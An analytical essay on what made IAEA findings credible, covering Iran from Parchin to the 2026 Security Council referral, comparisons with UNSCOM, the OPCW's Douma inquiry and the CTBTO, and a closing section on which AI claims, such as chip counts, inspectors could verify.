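Inspectors first asked to visit the building at Parchin in February 2012. Satellite images taken after that showed Iran covering it, replacing walls and part of the roof, demolishing five structures nearby and scraping the ground. When Yukiya Amano, the Director General, went inside on 20 September 2015, he saw signs of refurbishment but no chamber. Iranian technicians took the swipe samples while the agency monitored them. Critics thought this placed too much trust in Iran.

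Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the samples showed no trace of explosives or their ingredients. They contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to establish anything. New satellite images supported earlier signs that a large cylinder had stood there in the summer of 2000. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account, and that the alterations had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify. The agency still could not show what the cylinder had been for, so it did not answer Kelley's technical objection.

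Other details in the supplied documents proved accurate. Inspectors visited two of the three workshops in the missile papers and confirmed that their features matched the descriptions. Iran acknowledged much of what the agency had heard about its organisations. It also confirmed that a foreign explosives expert, who had spent much of his career in another country's weapons programme, had been in Iran between 1996 and 2001, but said he was there to make nanodiamonds. These matches made a crude forgery unlikely. But a well-informed forger could have used real workshops and people, and inspectors could not establish from their visits what the workshops had once made.

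The agency concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work on a nuclear explosive, which contradicted Iran's denial that a coordinated programme had existed. It also concluded that Iran had modelled such a device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were incomplete. The closing paragraphs of USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program* add that the activities never advanced beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. The IAEA had no credible indications of such work after 2009, or of any diversion of nuclear material connected with these activities.

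Governments wanted the nuclear deal to take effect, and on 15 December 2015 the Board closed its consideration of the matter. World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* reports that the Board adopted a resolution on Amano's findings at a meeting called to discuss them. The decision let Iran keep denying the programme without immediate penalty.

### The report of May 2025

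The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the deal's limits on enrichment. Also in 2018, Israeli agents removed an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. In 2019, the agency began asking about possible undeclared material at several places in Iran.

In November 2024 the Board asked for a comprehensive assessment, as the opening of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records. The agency delivered it on 31 May 2025. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, set out its findings about four sites:

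- **Lavisan-Shian:** in 2003 Iran used natural uranium there to make neutron sources, which can start the chain reaction in a bomb, and tested them in small-scale explosive systems.
- **Marivan:** Iran carried out explosive tests in 2003, four of them with full-scale implosion systems, which squeeze a bomb's core from all sides.
- **Varamin:** Iran ran a small uranium conversion plant until it cleared the site in late 2003 or 2004.
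- **Turquz-Abad:** Iran stored nuclear material or contaminated equipment there from 2009 to 2018. Nobody outside Iran knows where it went.

Inspectors had found processed uranium particles at the last three sites, despite Iran's efforts to clean them. At Lavisan-Shian, the clean-up was so thorough that inspectors could not take useful samples when they visited in 2004.

These findings went further than those of 2015, when the agency dismissed a possible discrepancy of several kilograms of natural uranium at a Tehran laboratory as within measurement error and said that one indicator of neutron-source work was weaker than it had first thought. By 2025 it judged that the uranium in the neutron sources had come from about 10 kg of undeclared metal made in experiments at the same laboratory. A discrepancy within measurement error could therefore still supply the raw material for weapons research.

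The agency judged that the first three sites had been part of an undeclared "structured" nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It also reported that it had "no credible indications" of an ongoing programme of this kind. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* calls that statement critical.

Albright and colleagues, who wanted the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council, thought the word "structured" was misleading. They argue that Iran continued its weapons work after 2003 on a smaller scale and hid it better. The word does make the agency's reassurance narrower than it sounds, since scattered research would not count as a structured programme. But the agency would have had good reason to report such research if it had known of any in 2025, and the doubts it did report were mostly about the past and about missing material.

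On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, on a resolution sponsored by the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025) argues that the agency's report "speaks for itself" about Iran's concealment and deception. The *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, from Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna, argues the opposite, that the absence of evidence of diversion confirmed that Iran's programme was peaceful. The agency had said neither. It had found no current weapons programme, but also that Iran would not explain material that ought to be accounted for.

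### Did the report serve as a pretext for war?

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, the day after the vote. The United States joined on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later. Iranian leaders blamed the agency as well as the attackers. According to *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, they claimed that the agency's report was politically motivated and had prompted the attacks. President Masoud Pezeshkian accused the agency of "false reports", and on 2 July he signed a law suspending cooperation with it.

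Iran and the agency also accused each other of misusing documents. Albright and colleagues note that the agency had reported conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential agency papers, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. A state that knows the questions in advance can prepare a cover story or remove evidence. In June 2025 Iranian media published what they described as leaked letters proving that Grossi was coordinating with Israel. Letters between Grossi and Israel's ambassador would not be improper in themselves, because Israel is a member of the agency. Giving Israel confidential inspection results would be serious, but correspondence alone does not establish that he did so.

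The report alone cannot have caused the attack. Israel must have prepared such a large campaign long before the report appeared, and it cited its own intelligence as the reason for attacking. In interviews during the bombing, Grossi said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Esmaeil Baghaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, replied that this statement came too late, because Western governments had already used the report to win their resolution.

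RUSI accepts part of Iran's complaint. The Board is political, Western governments proposed the resolution, and the vote was divided. The Board had also asked for the report. But the Secretariat's concerns went back many years and had appeared in its reports under several Directors General, which makes it hard to believe that Grossi invented them to suit Israel. The report went no further than calling some of Iran's behaviour "contrary to its obligations".

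The vote may still have made the attack easier to justify. If Grossi had changed the findings to prevent that, he would have been as political as Iran said he was. He could have given more prominence to the sentence about the lack of a current programme before the vote, when governments were deciding how to use the report, but this probably would not have changed Israel's plans.

### What could inspectors say about the damage?

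After the American strikes, President Donald Trump said the enrichment sites had been "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that the strikes had set the programme back by only months, and Iran's supreme leader said the attacks had achieved nothing significant. Many people looked to the agency for a neutral assessment of the damage.

The agency's inspectors were in a poor position to assess the damage. The agency halted its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of June. Satellite images showed craters and collapsed buildings but not the underground halls. Grossi reasoned that the enrichment plant at Fordow must have suffered very significant damage, because the bombs were powerful and centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration. He said that nobody, including the agency, could yet assess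 the damage underground.

Even a full survey of the ruins would not have settled the argument, because the governments were partly answering different questions. Trump was talking about buildings and machines, while the length of the delay also depended on how much enriched uranium had survived, whether Iran had spare centrifuges elsewhere, and how quickly its engineers could start again. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* described the three enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged, but how much uranium had survived was still unclear.

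### The Cairo arrangement

On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement in Cairo on how inspections could resume at all of Iran's declared sites, including the bombed ones. The agency was trying to reconcile Iran's new law with the safeguards agreement, which no national law can suspend (IAEA, 2025). It accepted that inspecting a bombed plant raises practical problems the standard procedures do not cover.

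The next day Araghchi said that any hostile action against Iran, including the return of UN sanctions, would nullify the document, according to Press TV's *Snapback sanctions, any hostile action will nullify Iran's new deal with IAEA* (2025). Britain, France and Germany had already started the "snapback", a procedure under the 2015 deal for restoring those sanctions that Russia and China could not veto. The sanctions returned at the end of September.

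The agency had negotiated a technical arrangement for returning to the sites, but Iran had made it conditional on decisions that the agency did not control. On 20 November the Board demanded that Iran account for its enriched uranium, and Iran declared the arrangement void the same day.

### A second war and a referral

Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian news site's condensed version of the agency's report of 13 November 2026, gives the fullest chronology of the following year. The table separates the agency's actions from those of governments.

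| 2026 | The agency | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| January to early February | Warned that without information and access it could not exclude diversion | Iran replied that continuing threats made normal inspections impossible |
| February | Saw regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels in satellite images and asked for access | Iran refused; Iran and the United States held indirect talks in Geneva, with Grossi advising |
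| 28 February | Stopped its inspections | The United States and Israel attacked Iran again |
| 10 June | Still lacked access to the bombed sites | The Board restated its finding of non-compliance and noted that the agency could not verify non-diversion |
| 17 June to 19 July | Sought access to a research reactor and laboratories in Tehran without success | Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum; Trump declared it over on 8 July, and Iran later announced countermeasures |
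| 9 September | Had called its lack of access a serious proliferation concern | The Board referred Iran to the Security Council |

The IAEA board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against the referral. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calls it "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block any action by the Council.

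Baghaei argued that the so-called non-compliance was a result of the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks cannot have caused the non-compliance found on 12 June 2025, because that finding came before them and concerned uranium traces that Iran had failed to explain for years. His argument is much stronger for the loss of access since then, because the attacks made the inspectors leave and gave Iran a reason to fear their return. The Board referred both matters together, which made it easier for Iran to cite the attacks in response to the earlier finding too.

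In October Iran sent the agency a further defence of its position. Grossi replied that the recent resolutions concerned possible undeclared material that the agency had identified since 2020 and Iran had still not explained. He said they did not reopen the questions of the 2015 assessment.

### A figure for June 2025

News reports throughout 2026 repeated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. This is the agency's estimate for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Inspectors had measured much of the stock before then, and the agency estimated later production from how the plants had been running. The agency had reported 408.6 kg for 17 May, so the estimated increase was about 1.2 kg a day.

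The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235. At 25 kg for each significant quantity, that is enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Since then, Iran may have moved, diluted or enriched some of it, and bombs may have buried or scattered some. The agency has said it believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, but it has not been able to go there and measure it.

Inspectors normally check highly enriched uranium once a month, but by November 2026 they had not seen Iran's for 17 months. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026) adds that they could not locate about 8,600 kg of low-enriched uranium either. The agency had lost continuity of knowledge. If Iran opened every site, inspectors could weigh what was there, but they could not say whether anything was missing until they worked out how much the bombing had destroyed.

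Iran declared one enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency still doesn't know exactly where in Isfahan the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

In its November report, the agency wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Inspectors who have seen nothing would have to write the same sentence whether the uranium was lying untouched under rubble, sitting in a guarded store, or being enriched for a bomb in a secret plant, so it cannot help anyone determine which is true.

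Iran's refusal to let inspectors in is weak evidence that it is hiding something. A government with nothing to hide would gain from showing it, but Iran has been bombed twice while negotiating with the United States, and it may fear that its enemies would use an inspection report to choose targets.

### Who still relies on the agency?

At a Board meeting on 19 November 2026, the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's statements that no technical reason now prevented inspectors from visiting the bombed sites (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran had written on 3 November that Trump's threats of further attacks ruled out normal inspections. Both statements may be true, because a site can be safe to enter and still be a likely target.

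The agency has lost access in Iran because of the dispute, but the damage to its reputation for competence is less clear. Iran calls the agency's reports politically influenced, but it mostly objects to how governments used them and to the agency not condemning the attacks as strongly as Iran wanted. The United States and Iran had just been at war, but they still chose the agency's inspectors to check the most sensitive part of a settlement. The memorandum that Trump and Pezeshkian signed in June 2026 provided for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under the agency's supervision as part of a final deal.

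The damage to the agency's authority may be greater in other countries. Iran had let inspectors into its main enrichment plants almost daily, and other governments bombed those plants anyway. RUSI warns that other states may conclude that openness gives no protection and could even help an enemy choose targets. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, asked French President Emmanuel Macron what guarantee Iran had against another attack if it cooperated. RUSI's commentary calls the question "entirely reasonable". The agency cannot give such a guarantee because it has no power to protect the sites it inspects.

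Inspectors still work at the Bushehr nuclear power station, which the bombing did not damage. They checked its fuel in September and October 2026 and were preparing to verify spent fuel that Iran plans to move into dry storage in 2027.

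## Which conditions made its findings credible?

This section calls a finding credible if it gives people who cannot check it good reason to believe it. Acceptance by the losing government would be too strict a test, leaving the agency with hardly any credible findings. In the disputes over North Korea, Syria, Iran, Iraq, Ukraine and Fukushima, no government promptly accepted a finding that went against it. The best sign of credibility is how governments with no stake in a dispute responded, and later evidence sometimes shows whether they were right.

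Seven conditions might explain why some of the agency's findings met this standard:

1. The claim concerns something that inspectors can measure or examine.
2. Inspectors have a legal right to reach it.
3. Independent laboratories analyse the evidence, and nobody with an interest in the result controls it on the way there.
4. The people who establish the facts do not decide what to do about them.
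5. The wording of a finding goes no further than the evidence.
6. The inspectors come from many countries and serve none of them.
7. The disputing parties have a reason to want the truth known.

A condition cannot be necessary if the agency produced a credible finding without it, so the cases can rule some of these out.

### What the agency's own cases show

Every question that the agency answered well concerned something that would have looked different if the claim had been false, such as the isotope ratio in plutonium or the letterhead on a forged contract. Where inspectors had little to compare, as with the papers on Iran's alleged missile work, they could say only that the information was credible overall. None of the cases is a counterexample, so having something measurable looks necessary for a credible finding.

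Access also seems necessary, since even the 2011 finding on Syria relied on particles collected during one early visit. The agency has sometimes gained access without a legal right to it. Japan invited it to Fukushima, and Pakistan handed over centrifuge parts it had no legal obligation to provide. Nor does a legal right guarantee access. Iran is legally required to admit inspectors, but they have not seen its highly enriched uranium since June 2025. The right helps most with governments that expect inspectors to expose them, because it makes refusing access a breach.

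The agency has sometimes relied on evidence it did not fully control. Pakistan chose which parts to supply, Iranian technicians took the swipes at Parchin, and much of the evidence on Iraq's aluminium tubes came from the Iraqi government's own documents. Critics could fairly object to each arrangement, though none made the finding worthless. Independent laboratories and secure custody therefore make findings more credible, and they matter more as distrust grows. The Fukushima measurements became harder for Beijing to dismiss once a Chinese laboratory had its own sample of the water.

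Restrained wording also helps. The agency said the Syrian building was "very likely" a reactor, so it had nothing to retract when excavators found the reactor's pipes. A Belfer Center article on the agency's approaching sixtieth anniversary calls for inspectors to explain the basis of each finding and how confident they are in it. An agency can do this while keeping its claims cautious, but confidentiality limits how much evidence it can show. Nobody yet knows how often the agency's "very likely" findings are right. If the phrase means nine times in ten, checking it would take dozens of findings that later evidence had confirmed or refuted, and the agency has only a handful.

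Disputes ended most completely where the government stood to gain from disclosure, as in South Africa and post-Assad Syria. Yet the IAEA's 2011 finding on Syria was already well supported while Assad was denying everything. A finding can therefore be credible whether or not the government wants the truth known, though the government may have to want it known before it will accept the finding.

Even the governments that enforce the rules do not always want violations known. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicity can weaken a rule by showing how often states break it and by making each violation look more threatening to other states. Enforcers who understand this will publicise only some violations.

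The agency's cases show little about the other two conditions, because both were present throughout. The same Statute separated the Secretariat from the Board whether or not governments believed the inspectors, and the staff were always multinational. The safeguards department now has about 870 people from nearly 100 countries, according to the IAEA, and about 275 of them regularly carry out inspections.

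A more general problem is that there are too few cases. Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, but the agency has had only about nine main disputes, several of them in the same countries. The conditions also tend to occur together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. For example, a government that wants the truth known will usually open its sites and let outsiders take samples. Comparing the IAEA with three other international bodies provides a partial check, because they lacked some of the conditions it had.

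### Intelligence, and the commission that lost Iraq's trust

Governments often learn of a secret plant before inspectors do, but they may not want to reveal what they know. If they publish an intercepted call, the target learns that somebody is listening. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that an international agency can solve this problem if it can keep secrets. A government can then share its information privately, and the agency can analyse it and act on it without exposing the source. Across all known cases of nuclear proliferation, Carnegie and Carson find that governments shared more intelligence once the IAEA could protect it better, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. However, the agency also gained environmental sampling and the Additional Protocol in the 1990s, so the effect of secrecy is hard to isolate.

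Secrecy gives the suppliers some influence over the agency. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, says in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026) that suppliers often insist that the agency neither show the material to the accused nor reveal who provided it. He thinks such material can justify a question, but that inspectors need their own evidence before going further.

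That rule is sensible, but it does not remove the bias in which questions inspectors ask. Suppose two countries each have five undeclared activities, and other governments send the agency tips about four of them in one country and none in the other. Inspectors who honestly check every tip will report four violations in the first country and none in the second. Each finding will be true, but a reader who compares the countries will wrongly conclude that the first has more undeclared activities.

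Russia has made this kind of complaint for years. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012), Russian diplomats objected to "intelligence-driven" safeguards, particularly after the agency's 2011 report on Iran's possible weapons work. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) concludes that sharing intelligence endangers both the intelligence services and the inspectors, but that verification cannot do without it. The Iranian case supports this conclusion, since inspectors learned of the Natanz plant from outside information.

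Intelligence can also flow from inspectors to governments, as happened at the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). The Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991 to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and governments lent it many of its staff. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. They also hid antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

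Gellman reported in the Post in March 1999 that Washington had told neither of UNSCOM's successive heads, Rolf Ekéus and Richard Butler, about the intelligence gathering, although the CIA had informed their American deputy. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman admitted the United States had gathered intelligence but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known. He said everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM uncover hidden weapons.

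UNSCOM never returned to Iraq after the air strikes of December 1998, and the Security Council replaced it a year later. Ekéus told the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official inquiry into the war, that the Council had dissolved "arguably [the] most successful inspection regime in disarmament history" (*UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*). The American-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons, which supports his assessment, but UNSCOM's effectiveness had not preserved its standing to carry out inspections.

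The spying was only part of the reason. Iraq had obstructed the commission for years, and the fullest reports of it appeared after the inspectors had left. But the reports of spying made it much harder to argue for sending the same people back. Hans Blix, who led the replacement body, said he wanted intelligence from governments but that it "must be a one-way street" (Los Angeles Times, 2002). The United States still pressed for the Security Council's permanent members to send their own experts with his teams, which France, Russia and Iraq saw as a cover for spying.

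The main lesson of UNSCOM is that impartial staff protect access. A government that thinks inspectors are collecting targets for its enemies has a strong reason to keep them out, even if their reports are accurate. But a multinational staff doesn't remove every source of suspicion. Rauf notes that the United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. He also recalls a perception that Yukiya Amano was closer to Washington than his predecessor, and says such impressions are hard to dispel.

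### Douma and the handling of dissent

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the global ban on chemical weapons. Its multinational inspectors, approved laboratories and chain-of-custody rules are much like the IAEA's. In 2018 it investigated an attack that killed dozens of people on 7 April in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. Western governments accused the Syrian air force of dropping chlorine cylinders, while Syria and Russia said the scene had been staged.

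Inspectors reached the site two weeks after the attack, when government forces already held the town, and they never examined the bodies. In March 2019 the OPCW reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. It did not say who, because the team had no mandate to assign blame.

Two months later, someone leaked an engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had worked in Douma. He thought the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. WikiLeaks then published internal messages in which another inspector complained about changes to a draft report. The OPCW replied that Henderson's assessment was not part of the official team's work, that outside experts had analysed the cylinders, and that both men had lacked access to evidence gathered later.

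The OPCW's answer was fairly strong, but it came after the leak. Its published report had not mentioned the disagreement, so readers learned of it from people who said the organisation had suppressed it. The IAEA handled a smaller disagreement better at Fukushima, where it published the Moscow laboratory's outlying tritium result and explained why it had excluded that result. Openness about dissent may belong on the list of conditions, although two cases are weak evidence.

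Douma also offers some evidence on whether separating facts from political judgement helps findings gain acceptance. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify who had used chemical weapons, over Russia's objection that this would make a technical body political. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders and killed 43 people. Russia and Syria rejected this finding, but they had also rejected the 2019 finding, even though it blamed nobody.

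Separating measurements from political decisions still lets an accused state dispute a decision without disputing the measurements, although governments often attack both. Alvira criticises Iran for attacking both after the Board's vote in June 2025, and warns that Iran's attacks on the Director General damage the agency's standing as an independent verifier.

After Assad's fall, three medical workers told the news agency AFP that his security services had pressured them into giving investigators false testimony about Douma. Their accounts support the OPCW's conclusion but also show how easily a government that controls witnesses can corrupt an investigation.

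### A monitor that cannot send inspectors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna monitors for nuclear explosions. Its 307 certified facilities around the world detect seismic waves, sound in the air and oceans, and radioactive traces, but it has no right to inspect a suspicious site. On 6 February 2026 a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on 22 June 2020.

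Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's Executive Secretary, said the same day that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). He also said that it could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. Within days China's ambassador in Vienna was citing the statement to refute the accusation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

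Christopher Yeaw of the U.S. State Department then said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at China's Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles away, and that the event was almost certainly a single explosion. He would not say whether Washington had other intelligence, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

Floyd (2026) said in a second statement, on 17 February, that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, but that the data were not enough to establish their cause with confidence. The coordinates he gave are about 60 km apart. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests* puts both events more than 100 km from the northern edge of the old Lop Nur test site. These locations fit poorly with a single blast there, though seismologists often cannot locate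 such weak signals precisely.

The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR did its own analysis. An explosion pushes outwards on the surrounding rock, so it tends to produce strong compression waves and weaker shear waves, the side-to-side motion typical of an earthquake. NORSAR found this pattern but warned that a natural earthquake can look the same when the data come mainly from one good station. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that NORSAR could not "confirm or refute" the accusation.

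The size of the signal does not settle the matter either. NORSAR's Ben Dando told NPR that a nuclear explosion of that magnitude would equal perhaps tens of tons of TNT. The United States says China muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Decoupling in hard rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, according to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences that Liang cites. A signal that looks like 20 tonnes could then come from an explosion of 400 to 800 tonnes. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) lists three possibilities: the event was too small for the network to detect, the data centre missed it, or it never happened.

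On-site inspection could test the claim, although the years since 2020 would make the work harder. But the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force, and nine of the 44 states that must ratify it first have not done so. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) point out in *Nuclear Testing* that the nine include both the accuser, the United States, and the accused, China. On 30 September 2026 the United States detonated chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its own detection of muffled blasts, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment*.

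The case supports the idea that inspectors need access, and it strengthens the argument for a legal right to it, since China, unlike Japan, has not invited inspectors in. It also shows how hard it can be to word findings with restraint. Floyd's first statement gave the detection limit, but in a different paragraph from the sentence saying that the network had detected nothing consistent with a test, so China could use that sentence without the limit. His second statement was more useful because it put the limit and the result together.

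### Can a promoter of nuclear power be a neutral inspector?

The IAEA has a potential conflict of interest that the other three bodies lack. *Inspectors for peace*, Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency, describes how it both promotes and polices nuclear science. Critics of the Fukushima review asked whether such an agency would tell the public that a nuclear discharge was dangerous. Their worry is reasonable, since the US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

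A bias of this kind should make the agency too reassuring. It could lead staff to play down a safety risk or avoid looking for a member's secret plant, as they did before 1991. It would not give them a motive to invent violations, so it does little to support Iran's complaints. The mandate also helps explain why many countries accept inspection. Governments that want help with cancer treatment, crops or electricity have a reason to join the agency and fund it, and they might not support one that only policed them.

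At Fukushima, the outside laboratories' results answer the criticism as it applies to the measurements. They don't settle who should choose the safety standards or whether a less enthusiastic agency would have insisted on comparing the discharge with longer storage.

### Where does the authority come from?

Scholars disagree about why anyone defers to the agency. *From Accountants to Detectives* (Weichselbraun, 2020) argues that the agency has to display technical authority convincingly, and that it did so through "bureaucratic objectivity". Inspectors followed set rules, so their findings did not seem to depend on who they were. This model suits counting cans of plutonium but not working out which secret routes to a bomb are plausible. Weichselbraun argues that the shift toward this second kind of work after Iraq undermined the old basis of the agency's authority.

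Weichselbraun told Ballesteros in an interview that the agency had first considered looking for every "possible" route, but found this too broad and chose "plausible" instead. This narrower search could still go wrong, because some states had chosen technologies that experts thought inefficient or outdated. Iraq, for example, enriched uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. Weichselbraun also said that the new analysis resembles the work of national intelligence services, which is one of the main reasons it is controversial.

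Russia's objections fit her account. But the old accounting did not deserve all of its reputation, since Iraq passed inspection while building a secret programme. Detective work produced the findings that later evidence confirmed most clearly, on Iraq's tubes and Syria's reactor. North Korea also rejected a laboratory measurement as firmly as Iran rejected documents from foreign governments. Detective work may therefore make governments less willing to agree to the agency's methods without making its findings less reliable.

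Cash and colleagues (2003) offer a way to separate these problems in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*. They concluded that science influences environmental decisions only if people see it as credible, relevant to their decisions and legitimate, meaning that those who produced it were fair to everyone affected. The Fukushima measurements were credible but had limited relevance to fishermen worried about frightened customers. Chinese officials who called the discharge "unilateral" were questioning its legitimacy. Cash and colleagues also warn that improving one quality can damage another. Secret intelligence, for example, can give inspectors better evidence while denying the accused a fair chance to reply.

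According to the political scientist Robert Brown's *Nuclear Authority* (2015), states give the agency power because they need a job done that they would not trust a rival to do. This explains why the United States and Iran both turned to the agency's inspectors in their 2026 memorandum, soon after fighting each other. It also explains why states hold some power back. Rauf told Gevorgyan that during the negotiations on the Additional Protocol, governments refused some of the authority the agency had asked for.

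Weichselbraun thinks competing national interests are too simple an explanation, as she wrote in a summary of her dissertation for CaMP Anthropology. The case of the Niger documents partly supports her view. The White House had strong reasons to stand by the uranium claim, yet it backed away within months. The agency's proof of forgery was very hard to dispute, though the White House was under other pressure too. Her view is partly compatible with the explanation based on national interests, since governments have more reason to use an agency whose methods have earned it a good reputation.

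Some critical scholars doubt that methods matter much for certain countries. They argue that Iran has to prove its innocence repeatedly, and that each inspection becomes a reason for further suspicion, because Western governments and publics decided long ago whose word to believe. Therme (2022), in *Seizing Nuclear Tehran*, cites polls in which 60 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of adults in nine European countries wrongly believed that Iran had nuclear weapons. Iraq is an even better example. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* recalls that inspectors had investigated identical aluminium tubes there in the 1990s, and that officials later repeated claims the inspectors had already disproved.

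The polls are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the people surveyed had probably never read the agency's reports. The agency never said that Iran had a bomb, but their mistake may reflect ignorance more than disbelief. Governments also have a reason other than prejudice to be suspicious of Iran, which is its record of concealment. South Africa, an outcast under apartheid, won acceptance of its account within months of admitting that it had built nuclear weapons. Critics could reply that its government was friendly to the West and about to leave power.

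A fairer test would be a distrusted government that cooperated for years and passed every inspection. Iran came closest between 2016 and 2018, when the agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits of the nuclear deal, and the United States still withdrew. But President Trump's main objections were that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles, neither of which inspections could have resolved.

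## Which claims about AI could an inspector measure?

Every credible IAEA finding concerned something the agency could measure or examine, so the first test for a disputed claim about AI is whether an inspector could measure or examine its subject. These claims fall into five kinds, and an inspector could check some much better than others.

| Claim | Example | What an inspector could examine | Main difficulty |
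|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips are | "All our chips are in this building" | Serial numbers, working hardware, response times | Sites that nobody declared |
| What a data centre computed | "We trained no model above the agreed size" | Power use, network traffic, saved copies of the model | Many of the tools are unfinished |
| What a model can do | "It cannot carry out a cyber-attack alone" | Its performance on set tasks | Failing a test does not prove inability |
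| Whether its protections hold | "Users cannot get weapons instructions from it" | Attempts to get round them | The next attempt may succeed |
| What future systems will do | "Next year's models will obey us" | Nothing yet | There is no system to test |

### Counting chips

Chips are the closest thing in AI to nuclear material. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised processors, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. A register could therefore track each new chip from the factory, much as nuclear plants keep account of their uranium.

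An inspector could then check the register by sampling, as the IAEA does with cans of plutonium. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing. A chip picked at random has a 99 per cent chance of being where it should be, so the chance that n checks all miss the problem is approximately

**0.99^n**

An inspector who looks for about 298 randomly chosen chips, only 0.3 per cent of the stock, has a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one is missing.

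The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock. If 1 per cent of a million chips were missing, about 298 checks would still be enough. If 100 of the original 100,000 were missing, the inspector would need about 2,950 checks, and if ten were missing, about 26,000. An inspector who finds a missing chip also learns little about how many are missing in total. If one chip in the sample of 298 were missing, the total could plausibly be anything from about ten to nearly 1,900.

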